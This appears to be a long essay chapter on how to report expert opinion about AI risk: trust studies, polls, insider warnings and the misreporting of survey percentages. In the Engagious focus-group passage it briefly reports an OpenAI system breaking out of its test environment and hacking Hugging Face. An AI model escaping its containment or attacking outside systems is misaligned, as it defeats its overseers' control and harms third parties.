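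The experiment had a 2 by 2 design that varied the critic's field and interests independently. The critic worked either in the relevant field or in another one, for example as an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist, and had either a vested interest or none that the item mentioned. In an item whose claim threatened sales of weight-loss pills, the critic worked either for a company that made them or for a university. Some interests were personal rather than financial, such as commitment to a rival theory. Every participant read all 16 items, four in each combination, and rated their trust in the first scientist and their belief in the claim from 0 to 10.

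Van Antwerpen and colleagues ran the experiment first on psychology students in Adelaide, then on an online sample with 22 nationalities, and finally on Australians recruited online.

| Average rating, 0–10 | Students (105) | International (110) | Australians (105) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the scientist, critic from another field | 6.54 | 6.55 | 7.05 |
| Trust in the scientist, critic from the same field | 5.83 | 6.03 | 6.55 |
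| Belief in the claim, critic from another field | 6.19 | 6.24 | 6.83 |
| Belief in the claim, critic from the same field | 5.54 | 5.94 | 6.37 |
| Trust in the scientist, critic with a stake | 6.32 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Trust in the scientist, critic without a stake | 6.05 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Belief in the claim, critic with a stake | 6.06 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
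| Belief in the claim, critic without a stake | 5.67 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Compared with a critic from another field, a critic from the right field lowered trust in the scientist by 0.5 to 0.7 points and belief in the claim by 0.3 to 0.7 points across the three samples. The critic's stake had a small effect on the students' belief and trust, and no detectable effect on anyone else. (The paper's abstract mentions only the effect on belief, but the results section also reports the one on trust.) Every item included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much criticism in itself lowers trust or belief.

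In the third experiment, van Antwerpen and colleagues also asked how trustworthy the critic was, and here the stake did matter. The Australians gave critics with a stake 3.96 points and critics without one 4.95. The critic's field mattered more, with 5.52 points for critics from the right field and 3.39 for the others. So these readers trusted a critic with a stake less, but his criticism lowered their trust in the other scientist and their belief in the claim at least as much. That is inconsistent, because an objection from a less reliable critic should lower belief in the claim less. Belief was even lower when the critic was a specialist with a stake, which van Antwerpen and colleagues did not expect and could not explain.

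Part of the reason may be that readers sometimes missed the conflict of interest. After each item, the Australians answered yes or no to whether the critic had suitable expertise and whether he had a conflict of interest. They got about 14 of 16 right on expertise and 12 of 16 on conflicts. Guessing would have given them about 8 on each.

Scientific literacy helped readers consider the critic's field more than his stake. Van Antwerpen and colleagues measured literacy in the first two experiments with a short quiz on facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and in the third with a harder test of reasoning about research. In all three samples, only people with higher scores considered the critic's field when deciding how far to trust the scientist. Only high-scoring students considered the critic's stake in that judgement, perhaps because psychology courses teach research methods. The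 high-scoring Australians were better at using both field and stake, but only when they rated the critic himself.

None of the 16 items concerned AI, and van Antwerpen and colleagues deliberately avoided political subjects. One of the claims was that moonlit nights lead a bird, the northern black swift, to fly above 4,000 metres. Few people have a prior opinion about that, and it is fairly clear who would be qualified to assess it. It is much less clear which field qualifies someone to judge whether AI could cause human extinction. When Eric Xing objected that an AI system could not easily get someone to build a deadly virus, his doctorate in molecular biology was relevant, but it would be of little help in judging whether an AI system would want to. Anyone compiling expert opinions therefore has to match each expert's field to the particular claim, which a label such as "AI expert" doesn't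 do.

### How Americans see AI scientists

Readers may also have an opinion of AI researchers as a group before they open a collection. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative panel about climate science in November 2023, and about AI and science in general in February 2024 and February 2025. In each survey, about 1,500 to 1,700 respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. Some of the average scores appear below, and a higher score is always more favourable.

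| Statement | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Unbiased in their area | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.24 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall rating of the three groups in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to a belief that AI research has unintended consequences, the measure on which AI scientists scored worst. But other scientists also scored fairly low on that measure, and the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was no larger there (0.52 points) than on shared values (0.52) or trustworthiness (0.59). The gap on competence was only 0.26.

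Americans mostly accept that AI scientists know their subject, but are more doubtful about their character and the effects of their work. Most collections introduce experts with prizes and job titles, which are evidence of competence but do little to address these doubts.

Ratings of AI scientists were also less partisan than ratings of other scientists. Averaged across all the statements, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31 percent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists but 2 percent for AI scientists in 2025. Compilers should therefore be careful about borrowing lessons from climate communication that depend on party loyalty.

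This could have changed since February 2025. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A politician's dismissal can turn a technical question into a partisan one. The averages also cover AI science as a whole, so they can't show whether people trust a professor who studies AI more than a company researcher who builds it.

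### When insiders warn about their own product

Statements against the speaker's own interest usually deserve some belief, because people rarely invent faults in things they are trying to sell. An executive who says that his own product could kill everyone seems to be making such a statement, but this is a reason to believe him only if the warning harms his interests.

Goldman's likelihood ratio shows how much depends on that. Here the reader wants to know whether an executive believes his own warning, so the ratio is

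P(he warns, if he believes it) / P(he warns, if he does not).

Suppose that 40 percent of executives who believe in the danger warn about it in public. If warnings drive customers away, perhaps only 4 percent of disbelievers would warn. Believers are then 10 times as likely to warn, so a reader who starts at 50 percent should end up 91 percent confident that an executive who warns is sincere. If warnings attract investors, perhaps 30 percent of disbelievers would warn. Believers are then only 1.33 times as likely to warn, and the same reader should reach only 57 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why two reasonable readers can react so differently to the same warning if they disagree about how warnings affect business.

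Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) reported the suspicion that talk of extinction helps to advertise the industry's products. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) made a similar case about executives' warnings of lost jobs and social upheaval. Describing AI as dangerous can hurt a company by frightening consumers, but it also helps it appeal to investors by suggesting that only a few companies can build AI safely. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before the article appeared. The article also allowed that the warnings might be honest, and quoted Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, as saying that some executives defend them as genuine concern.

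People who make this accusation can have interests too. In April 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his warning of a serious employment crisis soon after his company announced a model it considered too powerful for general release. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). By mid-September, Altman had joined Amodei in calling for slower development of advanced AI. A collection that quoted only the April remark would give readers an outdated account of Altman's views.

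Insiders also differ in how much they lose by issuing a warning. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he issued his, whereas a chief executive normally keeps both his post and his shares. An employee who speaks publicly and stays may anger colleagues or lose a promotion. The more people stand to lose, the less likely they are to issue a warning they don't believe. But their willingness to accept the loss is evidence only of sincerity, since people have given up good jobs for beliefs that turned out to be false.

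#### What the public makes of these warnings

In a poll commissioned by Politico, Public First asked 2,064 US adults about the danger of AI and the sincerity of the people warning about it. The poll ran online from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain that it could, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

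About half of the respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. In The Express Tribune's wording, another 26 percent saw the warnings as marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter gave neither answer. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) uses the phrase "marketing stunt" for the 26 percent's view, which sounds more cynical.

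The Public First poll supports a weaker claim than Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Public First asked its questions once, after the warnings had appeared, so the answers can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. People also didn't need to trust the leaders to see a danger. If 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and about 50 percent thought the leaders were sincere, then at least about 13 percent saw the risk without saying the leaders were sincere. Believing that someone is sincere is also different from trusting them. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published two weeks later, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

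Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". The summary leaves out that these respondents saw "at least a moderate risk" of this. People who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, but the 63 percent doesn't include them. The two highest answers together drew 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk of human extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH reported in October.

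The partisan gap also differs between the two polls. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk. The polls used different questions and definitions of party, so they don't show that the gap is growing. But a partisan gap in views of the risk is compatible with the small gap Walter and colleagues found in views of the scientists.

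#### Warnings compared with an incident

Focus groups give some evidence of how people respond to appeals to insiders' authority. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to a message, to show how they felt about each part. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

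For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the OpenAI system that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script was much more persuasive and that participants no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering.

This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Engagious was looking for messages that build support for regulation, so it measured persuasion, not whether participants became better informed.

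The result still fits Goldman's account. A lay reader can't check whether Amodei is right about future systems, but can check whether an attack on Hugging Face took place. A compiler can therefore print the evidence an expert cites beside the expert's name. The compiler should also explain the limits of that evidence, since a hacking incident shows that an AI system escaped its restrictions once, and extinction would require much more.

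### What to print beside each name

A compiler can help readers by printing each expert's employer, field and stake next to the quotation. The compiler should also explain what the employer does, since many readers won't know that Anthropic develops AI systems as well as warning about them. The field listed should be the one relevant to the quoted claim. If an expert on image recognition is talking about biological weapons, the compiler can note that he hasn't worked on them.

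Stakes are harder to describe. Company shares are an obvious one, but van Antwerpen and colleagues also counted commitment to a rival theory, and AI has many rival theories. A researcher who has spent 20 years arguing that AI will escape human control has something to lose if proved wrong, and so does one who has spent 20 years calling the idea absurd. If a compiler lists the interests of only one side, the disclosures will themselves bias the collection. Professional ties can also be stakes. Chivers noted that Paul Christiano, who endorsed Coxon's warning, had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Knowing this helps readers judge how independent Christiano's opinion is from the thinking at Anthropic, though it doesn't make him wrong.

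An entry for Evan Hubinger could therefore read: "Evan Hubinger researches AI safety at Anthropic, which develops AI systems of the kind he warns about. Alarm about AI may help the company raise money, or may lead to laws that restrict it." This is longer than "top AI expert", but it shows readers what his stake is and that it could lead him to overstate or understate the risk.

The wording of a disclosure probably matters. Hendriks and colleagues' participants reacted strongly to a neurologist accused of putting profit before safety, but they knew almost nothing else about him. Most of van Antwerpen and colleagues' participants barely reacted to a critic's commercial employer, which was described in a few words in a news item. Readers may overlook a bare affiliation, whereas an accusation may lead them to dismiss everything the expert knows. A plain sentence that states the interest without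 alleging bad faith is a reasonable compromise, although neither experiment tested one.

Telling readers an expert's field is most likely to help, because readers in all three of van Antwerpen and colleagues' samples used that information. People with lower scientific literacy tended not to, so it helps to spell out the connection: "She studies computer security, and this claim is about computer security." Disclosing an expert's stake helps less reliably. Van Antwerpen and colleagues recommend that journalists disclose both, but warn that disclosure is not enough and advise them to assess their sources before reporting a disagreement at all. The same advice applies to collections. If a compiler thinks an expert's stake makes his testimony worthless, it is better to leave him out, because many readers will take the quotation at face value whatever disclosure appears beneath it.

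## Reporting experts' probability estimates

Many of the experts in a collection will have estimated the risk as a percentage. Percentages are shorter than arguments and easier to compare, but even an accurately quoted one can mislead readers if the compiler leaves out how many people gave it, which outcome they had in mind or what they assumed.

### Four true headlines from one survey

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but did not publish the results of the latest round until September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. About 10 percent replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

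The survey's most quoted question is how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording covers more than extinction, so someone who imagines humanity surviving under permanent machine control can give the same answer as someone who imagines everyone dead. In the 2024 round, 1,489 people answered one of three versions of this question. Their mean answer was about 18 percent and the median was 10 percent. Fifty-one percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

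A compiler could write any of the headlines below from these results. In each, "the risk" means the whole outcome described in the question. The conclusions in the third column are plausible guesses, not experimental findings.

| Headline | Figure used | What a reader may conclude | What the headline leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI researchers put the risk at 18 percent on average" | Mean | Most researchers think the risk is nearly one in five | At least half of them said 10 percent or less |
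| "Typical AI researcher puts the risk at 10 percent" | Median | Researchers roughly agree on 10 percent | About a quarter said 1 percent or less, and about a quarter said 25 percent or more |
| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk" | Share at or above 10 percent | Half the field is alarmed | The other half gave a lower figure |
| "Three in four AI researchers put the risk below 25 percent" | Share below 25 percent | Most researchers are relaxed | Someone who fears a 20 percent chance of extinction is among the three in four |

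The mean is so much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. If ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 8, 12, 15, 25, 40 and 75 percent, their mean is 18.2 percent and their median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 10 percent. Only three of the answers are above the mean. If the highest answer were 95 percent instead of 75, the mean would rise to 20.2 percent and the median would still be 10 percent.

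A reader who trusts all ten researchers equally, and has no idea which of them is right, should use the mean and put the risk at 18.2 percent, because the researcher who says 75 percent might be right. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary researcher believes. News reports rarely explain whether a figure is a mean or a median, and many readers take "on average" to mean "typically".

Shares have a different weakness, which is that the compiler picks the threshold. The writer Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, quotes 1 percent as the 25th percentile of the same survey, so "three in four researchers see at least a 1 percent risk" would be as true as the last headline in the table. A short passage can avoid the problem by giving several points of the distribution:

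In December 2024, 1,489 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. About half said 10 percent or more. About a quarter said 1 percent or less, and about a quarter said 25 percent or more.

The survey's date belongs in the passage because the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. A reader who saw the survey alongside the warnings of September 2026 could easily mistake it for a reaction to them.

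### What happened to the 5 percent of 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the previous round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 1,321 who answered the general version of the extinction question gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures for comparison with a university audience.

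The median of 5 percent became the best-known result, and journalists reported it in several ways. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey but correctly reports that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more. IFLScience called 5 percent the "mean prediction", although the true mean was more than three times as high. VentureBeat told readers that respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of severe disempowerment or even extinction. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that only between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability that high, depending on the question.

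Even AI Impacts made a small error in a January 2024 post, which DailyAI reproduced. It wrote that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%", but the paper's wording is "at least" 10%. The difference matters more here than it would for most quantities, because people asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, and many of those in the group probably answered exactly 10%.

Round numbers can also make changes in the median misleading. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent, which would support the headline "AI researchers' fear of extinction doubles in a year". The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Suppose that 49 of 100 researchers say 10 percent or more and the next 30 all say 5 percent. The median is 5 percent. If two of those 30 switch to 10 percent, the median becomes 10 percent, even though the other 98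 answers are unchanged and the mean has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point. The real change was larger than in this example, but "doubles" still greatly exaggerates it.

### How wording changes experts' answers

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains why the extinction question has three versions. The general version has no time limit, another covers only the next 100 years, and the third concerns extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts assigns the versions at random, so any large difference between the answers should come from the wording and not from the respondents.

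In 2023, the version about loss of control had a median answer of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general version. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The longer wording probably raised the estimates by giving respondents a story to imagine, since people often judge an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen.

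Questions about dates show a much larger effect. AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. A job is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, respondents gave a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. The survey team is not sure why, but suggests that the different definitions and wording contribute.

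A 20-year-old choosing a career would draw opposite conclusions from these two dates. Changing the question moves the date by 56 years, about three times as much as the survey's most reported trend, in which the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042 over four rounds. A compiler who prints either date should print the other beside it, because readers who see only 2042 will think researchers have a much firmer view than they do.

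The answer format can matter even more. Grace discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues (2023) told people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A change of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

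If the same thing happened with AI researchers, their answers of 5 and 10 percent might mean little more than "not zero". Grace doubts it. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave far higher figures, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny one. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not. If people were merely confused about small probabilities, more thought should have lowered their estimates. These are good reasons to think that researchers who say 10 percent don't mean one in a million, but weaker reasons to think that they would say 10 percent again if asked in a different format.

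Such differences make polls hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard who answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before a talk. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, while the median among the researchers in the survey was 5 percent. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, more than two years after the survey. They also ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. The two medians therefore don't show that the public is ten times as worried as the experts.

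"Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is too long for a headline, but shortening it to "extinction risk" can mislead readers. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and there is some evidence that the fraction is low. She adds that the simplification may mislead more than one would expect, because "extinction" and "disempowerment" can bring different causes to mind. If a headline has no room for both outcomes, "catastrophic and permanent harm to humanity" is vaguer than "extinction" but closer to the question researchers answered.

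### Conditions that disappear

Some estimates apply only if a certain condition is met. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, in 2050. The experts gave this date on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100. If a report leaves out that assumption, "experts expect AGI in 2050" sounds as if the typical expert sees an even chance of AGI by that year.

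Suppose an expert is 80 percent confident that AGI will arrive this century. If it does, he thinks it as likely as not to come by 2050. His overall probability for 2050 is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent.

If a survey asks for the year by which AGI is 50 percent likely to exist, assuming it is ever built, an expert who sees a 60 percent chance of it ever being built could answer 2050 while putting the chance of AGI by 2050 at 30 percent. Readers therefore can't work out from the published date how likely the panel thinks AGI is by 2050 unless they also learn how likely the panel thinks AGI is at all.

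Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains a more political example. Its experts saw roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. With no assumption about AI, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a reader would need two further numbers:

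P(backsliding) = P(backsliding, if rapid) × P(rapid) + P(backsliding, if not rapid) × P(not rapid).

If rapid progress had a 20 percent chance, and backsliding had a 5 percent chance without it, the overall chance of backsliding would be 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 9 percent. The 20 and 5 percent figures are invented, but they show how much lower the overall chance could be than the 25 percent estimate, which assumes rapid progress.

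The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that AI had developed in line with a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23 percent. The institute's report at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, without the question's wording, which the institute restored after critics objected. An expert who was certain that exactly 23 of 100 panelists would choose "rapid" could have answered 23 percent while thinking it impossible that most of them would choose it.

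When a report leaves out a condition attached to an individual expert's estimate, that condition is often about what governments will do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two estimates from September 2026 and includes their terms. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams would look more pessimistic if only the percentages were listed. But if he thought there was a 50 percent chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 percent.

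A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that some forecasters may give a low estimate of AI risk because they expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. Anyone who cites that estimate as a reason not to restrict it has misunderstood the forecast. Compilers who can still reach their experts should ask what each one assumes about regulation, since few will mention it unprompted.

### The "10 percent chance" of September 2026

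Some of the press changed Evan Hubinger's estimate, even though he gave it in one short sentence in his reply to Jacob Coxon. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The article reports that this was his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

The most visible summary was less careful. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, omits "greater than". The bullet points above the article attribute the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and apply it to "this decade", although it came from one man and covered the next ten years, not the roughly four left in the decade. If the danger were spread evenly over time, a 10 percent chance in the next ten years would be only about 4 percent by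 the end of 2030. Coxon had spoken of "the end of the decade" but gave no percentage, and the summary seems to merge the two men's statements. The article quotes both men correctly, but people who read only the bullet points won't see those quotes.

The summary also gives a "10% chance that advanced AI *could*" wipe out humanity. Taken literally, this is the probability that AI will become capable of doing so, which ought to be higher than the probability that it will. Most readers probably don't notice the "could", but compilers should still write "a 10 percent chance that AI will" if that is what the expert meant.

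Other outlets changed an estimate's source or the outcome it referred to. The summary line of Scribner's (2026) explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, refers to "Anthropic's warning", as though the company had issued it. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* gives Hubinger's figure and, a few paragraphs later, a 25 percent estimate from his chief executive, Dario Amodei. That estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which may include much besides extinction, so it doesn't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger. In Turkey, Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* attributed an extinction risk estimate of at least 10 percent to "experts", though it came from Neel Nanda alone, and a subheading omitted the "at least".

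A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr carried in Greek as *Bloomberg*, did better in the same space. It reported that one serving Anthropic employee saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. That sentence includes the probability, the outcome, the time frame and the employee's affiliation, and leaves out only his name.

By October, readers could have met the figure of 10 percent in at least four senses.

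| Source of the figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, above 10 percent | AI kills all humans | The next decade | None stated |
| Nanda, at least 10 percent | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey, median of 10 percent | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None |
| MIT Delphi study, at least 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks | A catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths | Five years | No further measures |

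Bloomberg's article adds another 10 percent figure. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, so this 10 percent is a share of people, not a probability.

These numbers measure different things, but a reader who sees them one after another could reasonably think that several independent investigations had reached the same result. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* handles this fairly well. It presents the survey after Nanda's estimate, as the view of a wider sample, and gives the mean, the median, the number of answers and the outcome in full.

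Readers may also ask a chatbot, and are likely to get the same number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Such models learn from text that includes coverage of these surveys, so their agreement with the experts, like that of Goldman's follower, probably adds no evidence.

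### Words in place of numbers

A compiler might prefer words to numbers because numbers often lose their context, but readers can interpret the same words very differently. Chivers reported that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI. The phrase is openly imprecise, and a reader could take it to mean 1 percent or 40 percent. Bloomberg's journalists wrote that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds were still worryingly high. "Probably not" could mean any probability below 50 percent.

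Survey questions with verbal answers have the same difficulty. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4 percent of researchers thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech. Another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. Someone who believes in a 5 percent chance of extinction could choose "very plausible" because that is a major risk, while someone else with the same belief could choose a lower answer because 5 percent is a small number.

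The best evidence on how lay readers understand such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" as at least 90 percent, "unlikely" as at most 33 percent, and "very unlikely" as at most 10 percent. David Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC* (2009), asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability they thought each phrase conveyed. Their answers differed from the official definitions even when they could consult them.

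Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work with samples from 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers consistently interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each phrase, readers came closer to the intended meaning and distinguished the phrases better.

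If readers interpret phrases about AI risk as closer to 50 percent than intended, the error would matter most for low probabilities. About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave estimates for extinction or disempowerment that count as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. A compiler who used that phrase to reassure readers might leave them with a higher estimate than the researchers gave. Adding the number, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)", should work better if readers interpret AI estimates as they do climate estimates. The climate studies don't show whether the same holds for human extinction, where some readers may feel that any probability above zero is large.

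### Adding up several forecasts

Readers of a collection of expert opinion have to combine the forecasts in it. Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people combine forecasts differently depending on whether they are given in words or numbers. When two advisers each gave an event a 60 percent chance, people tended to settle on about 60 percent, but when both called it "likely", people tended to conclude that it was "very likely". Over eight studies, the difference appeared for both hypothetical and real events, and for both likely and unlikely ones.

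Readers therefore seem to average forecasts given as numbers, but to count each forecast given in words as further support. Neither habit is always right. Suppose a reader and two experts all start by putting the risk at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Each expert then studies some evidence and arrives at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The evidence has multiplied each expert's odds by 11.

If the two experts studied the same evidence, the reader should also go to 10 percent. If their evidence was entirely separate, he should multiply by 11 twice:

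1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99, which is a probability of about 55 percent.

The starting point matters just as much. If everyone had started at 30 percent, each expert's evidence would have lowered the estimate, and two estimates of 10 percent based on separate evidence would combine to about 3 percent. A list of estimates alone doesn't show the starting points or how much the evidence overlaps, so nobody can combine the estimates properly.

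AI researchers read many of the same papers and know about the same incidents, so averaging their estimates is probably more accurate than counting them. This is a reason to quote their numbers where they have given any. Five experts who each speak of a "serious risk" may leave a reader more alarmed than any of the five. Similarly, several sceptics who each call extinction "unlikely" could leave a reader less worried than any of them, though Budescu's results suggest an opposing effect, and Mislavsky and Gaertig did not study extinction.

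### Does asking for a probability hide what researchers think?

Some researchers object to asking experts for these estimates at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that surveys such as AI Impacts' treat respondents as if their expertise let them see the future. Evidence about new technologies is uncertain, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Asking for a probability of extinction turns this uncertainty into a number and leaves respondents no room to say that they would rather talk about a different risk.

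A survey from the summer of 2024 included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Each of the 3,718 written answers was assigned up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use came up in 10.6 percent of answers, misuse in 9.9 percent, misinformation in 8.8 percent and the effect on jobs in 7.1 percent. Only 3 percent concerned existential risk. One respondent drew a distinction that a percentage could not have conveyed. He was not worried about a rogue superintelligence, but about how people would use much less intelligent systems for their own benefit.

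The objection is strongest against headlines that reduce a survey to a median. It is less convincing against the surveys themselves, because a full set of probabilities shows the diversity of opinion rather well. In 2023 the answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, according to the paper on language models, and a reader who learns this will not think that researchers agree. However, a single probability doesn't show how confident the researcher is in it. One researcher may say 10 percent after years of study, and another because it seemed a socially acceptable answer.

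But answers given in words can also hide differences between experts. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible and one who gives it a 25 percent chance can both write "misinformation" when asked for a single worry, and their answers would be counted as the same. Sorting the answers into categories also requires judgement. O'Donovan and colleagues had a separate category for alignment and control, at 4 percent, and another team might have placed some of those answers under existential risk.

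The 3 percent figure has already lost its context, as the 5 percent figure did. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports the share whose greatest worry was extinction as if it were the share who worry about it at all. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 46 percent thought powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 percent for the spread of false information. Portfolio's reporter points out that the surveys are compatible, since a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about everyday harms. The two groups of respondents also differ, and each team has criticised the other's methods. Grace puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent because they count everyone who started the questionnaire.

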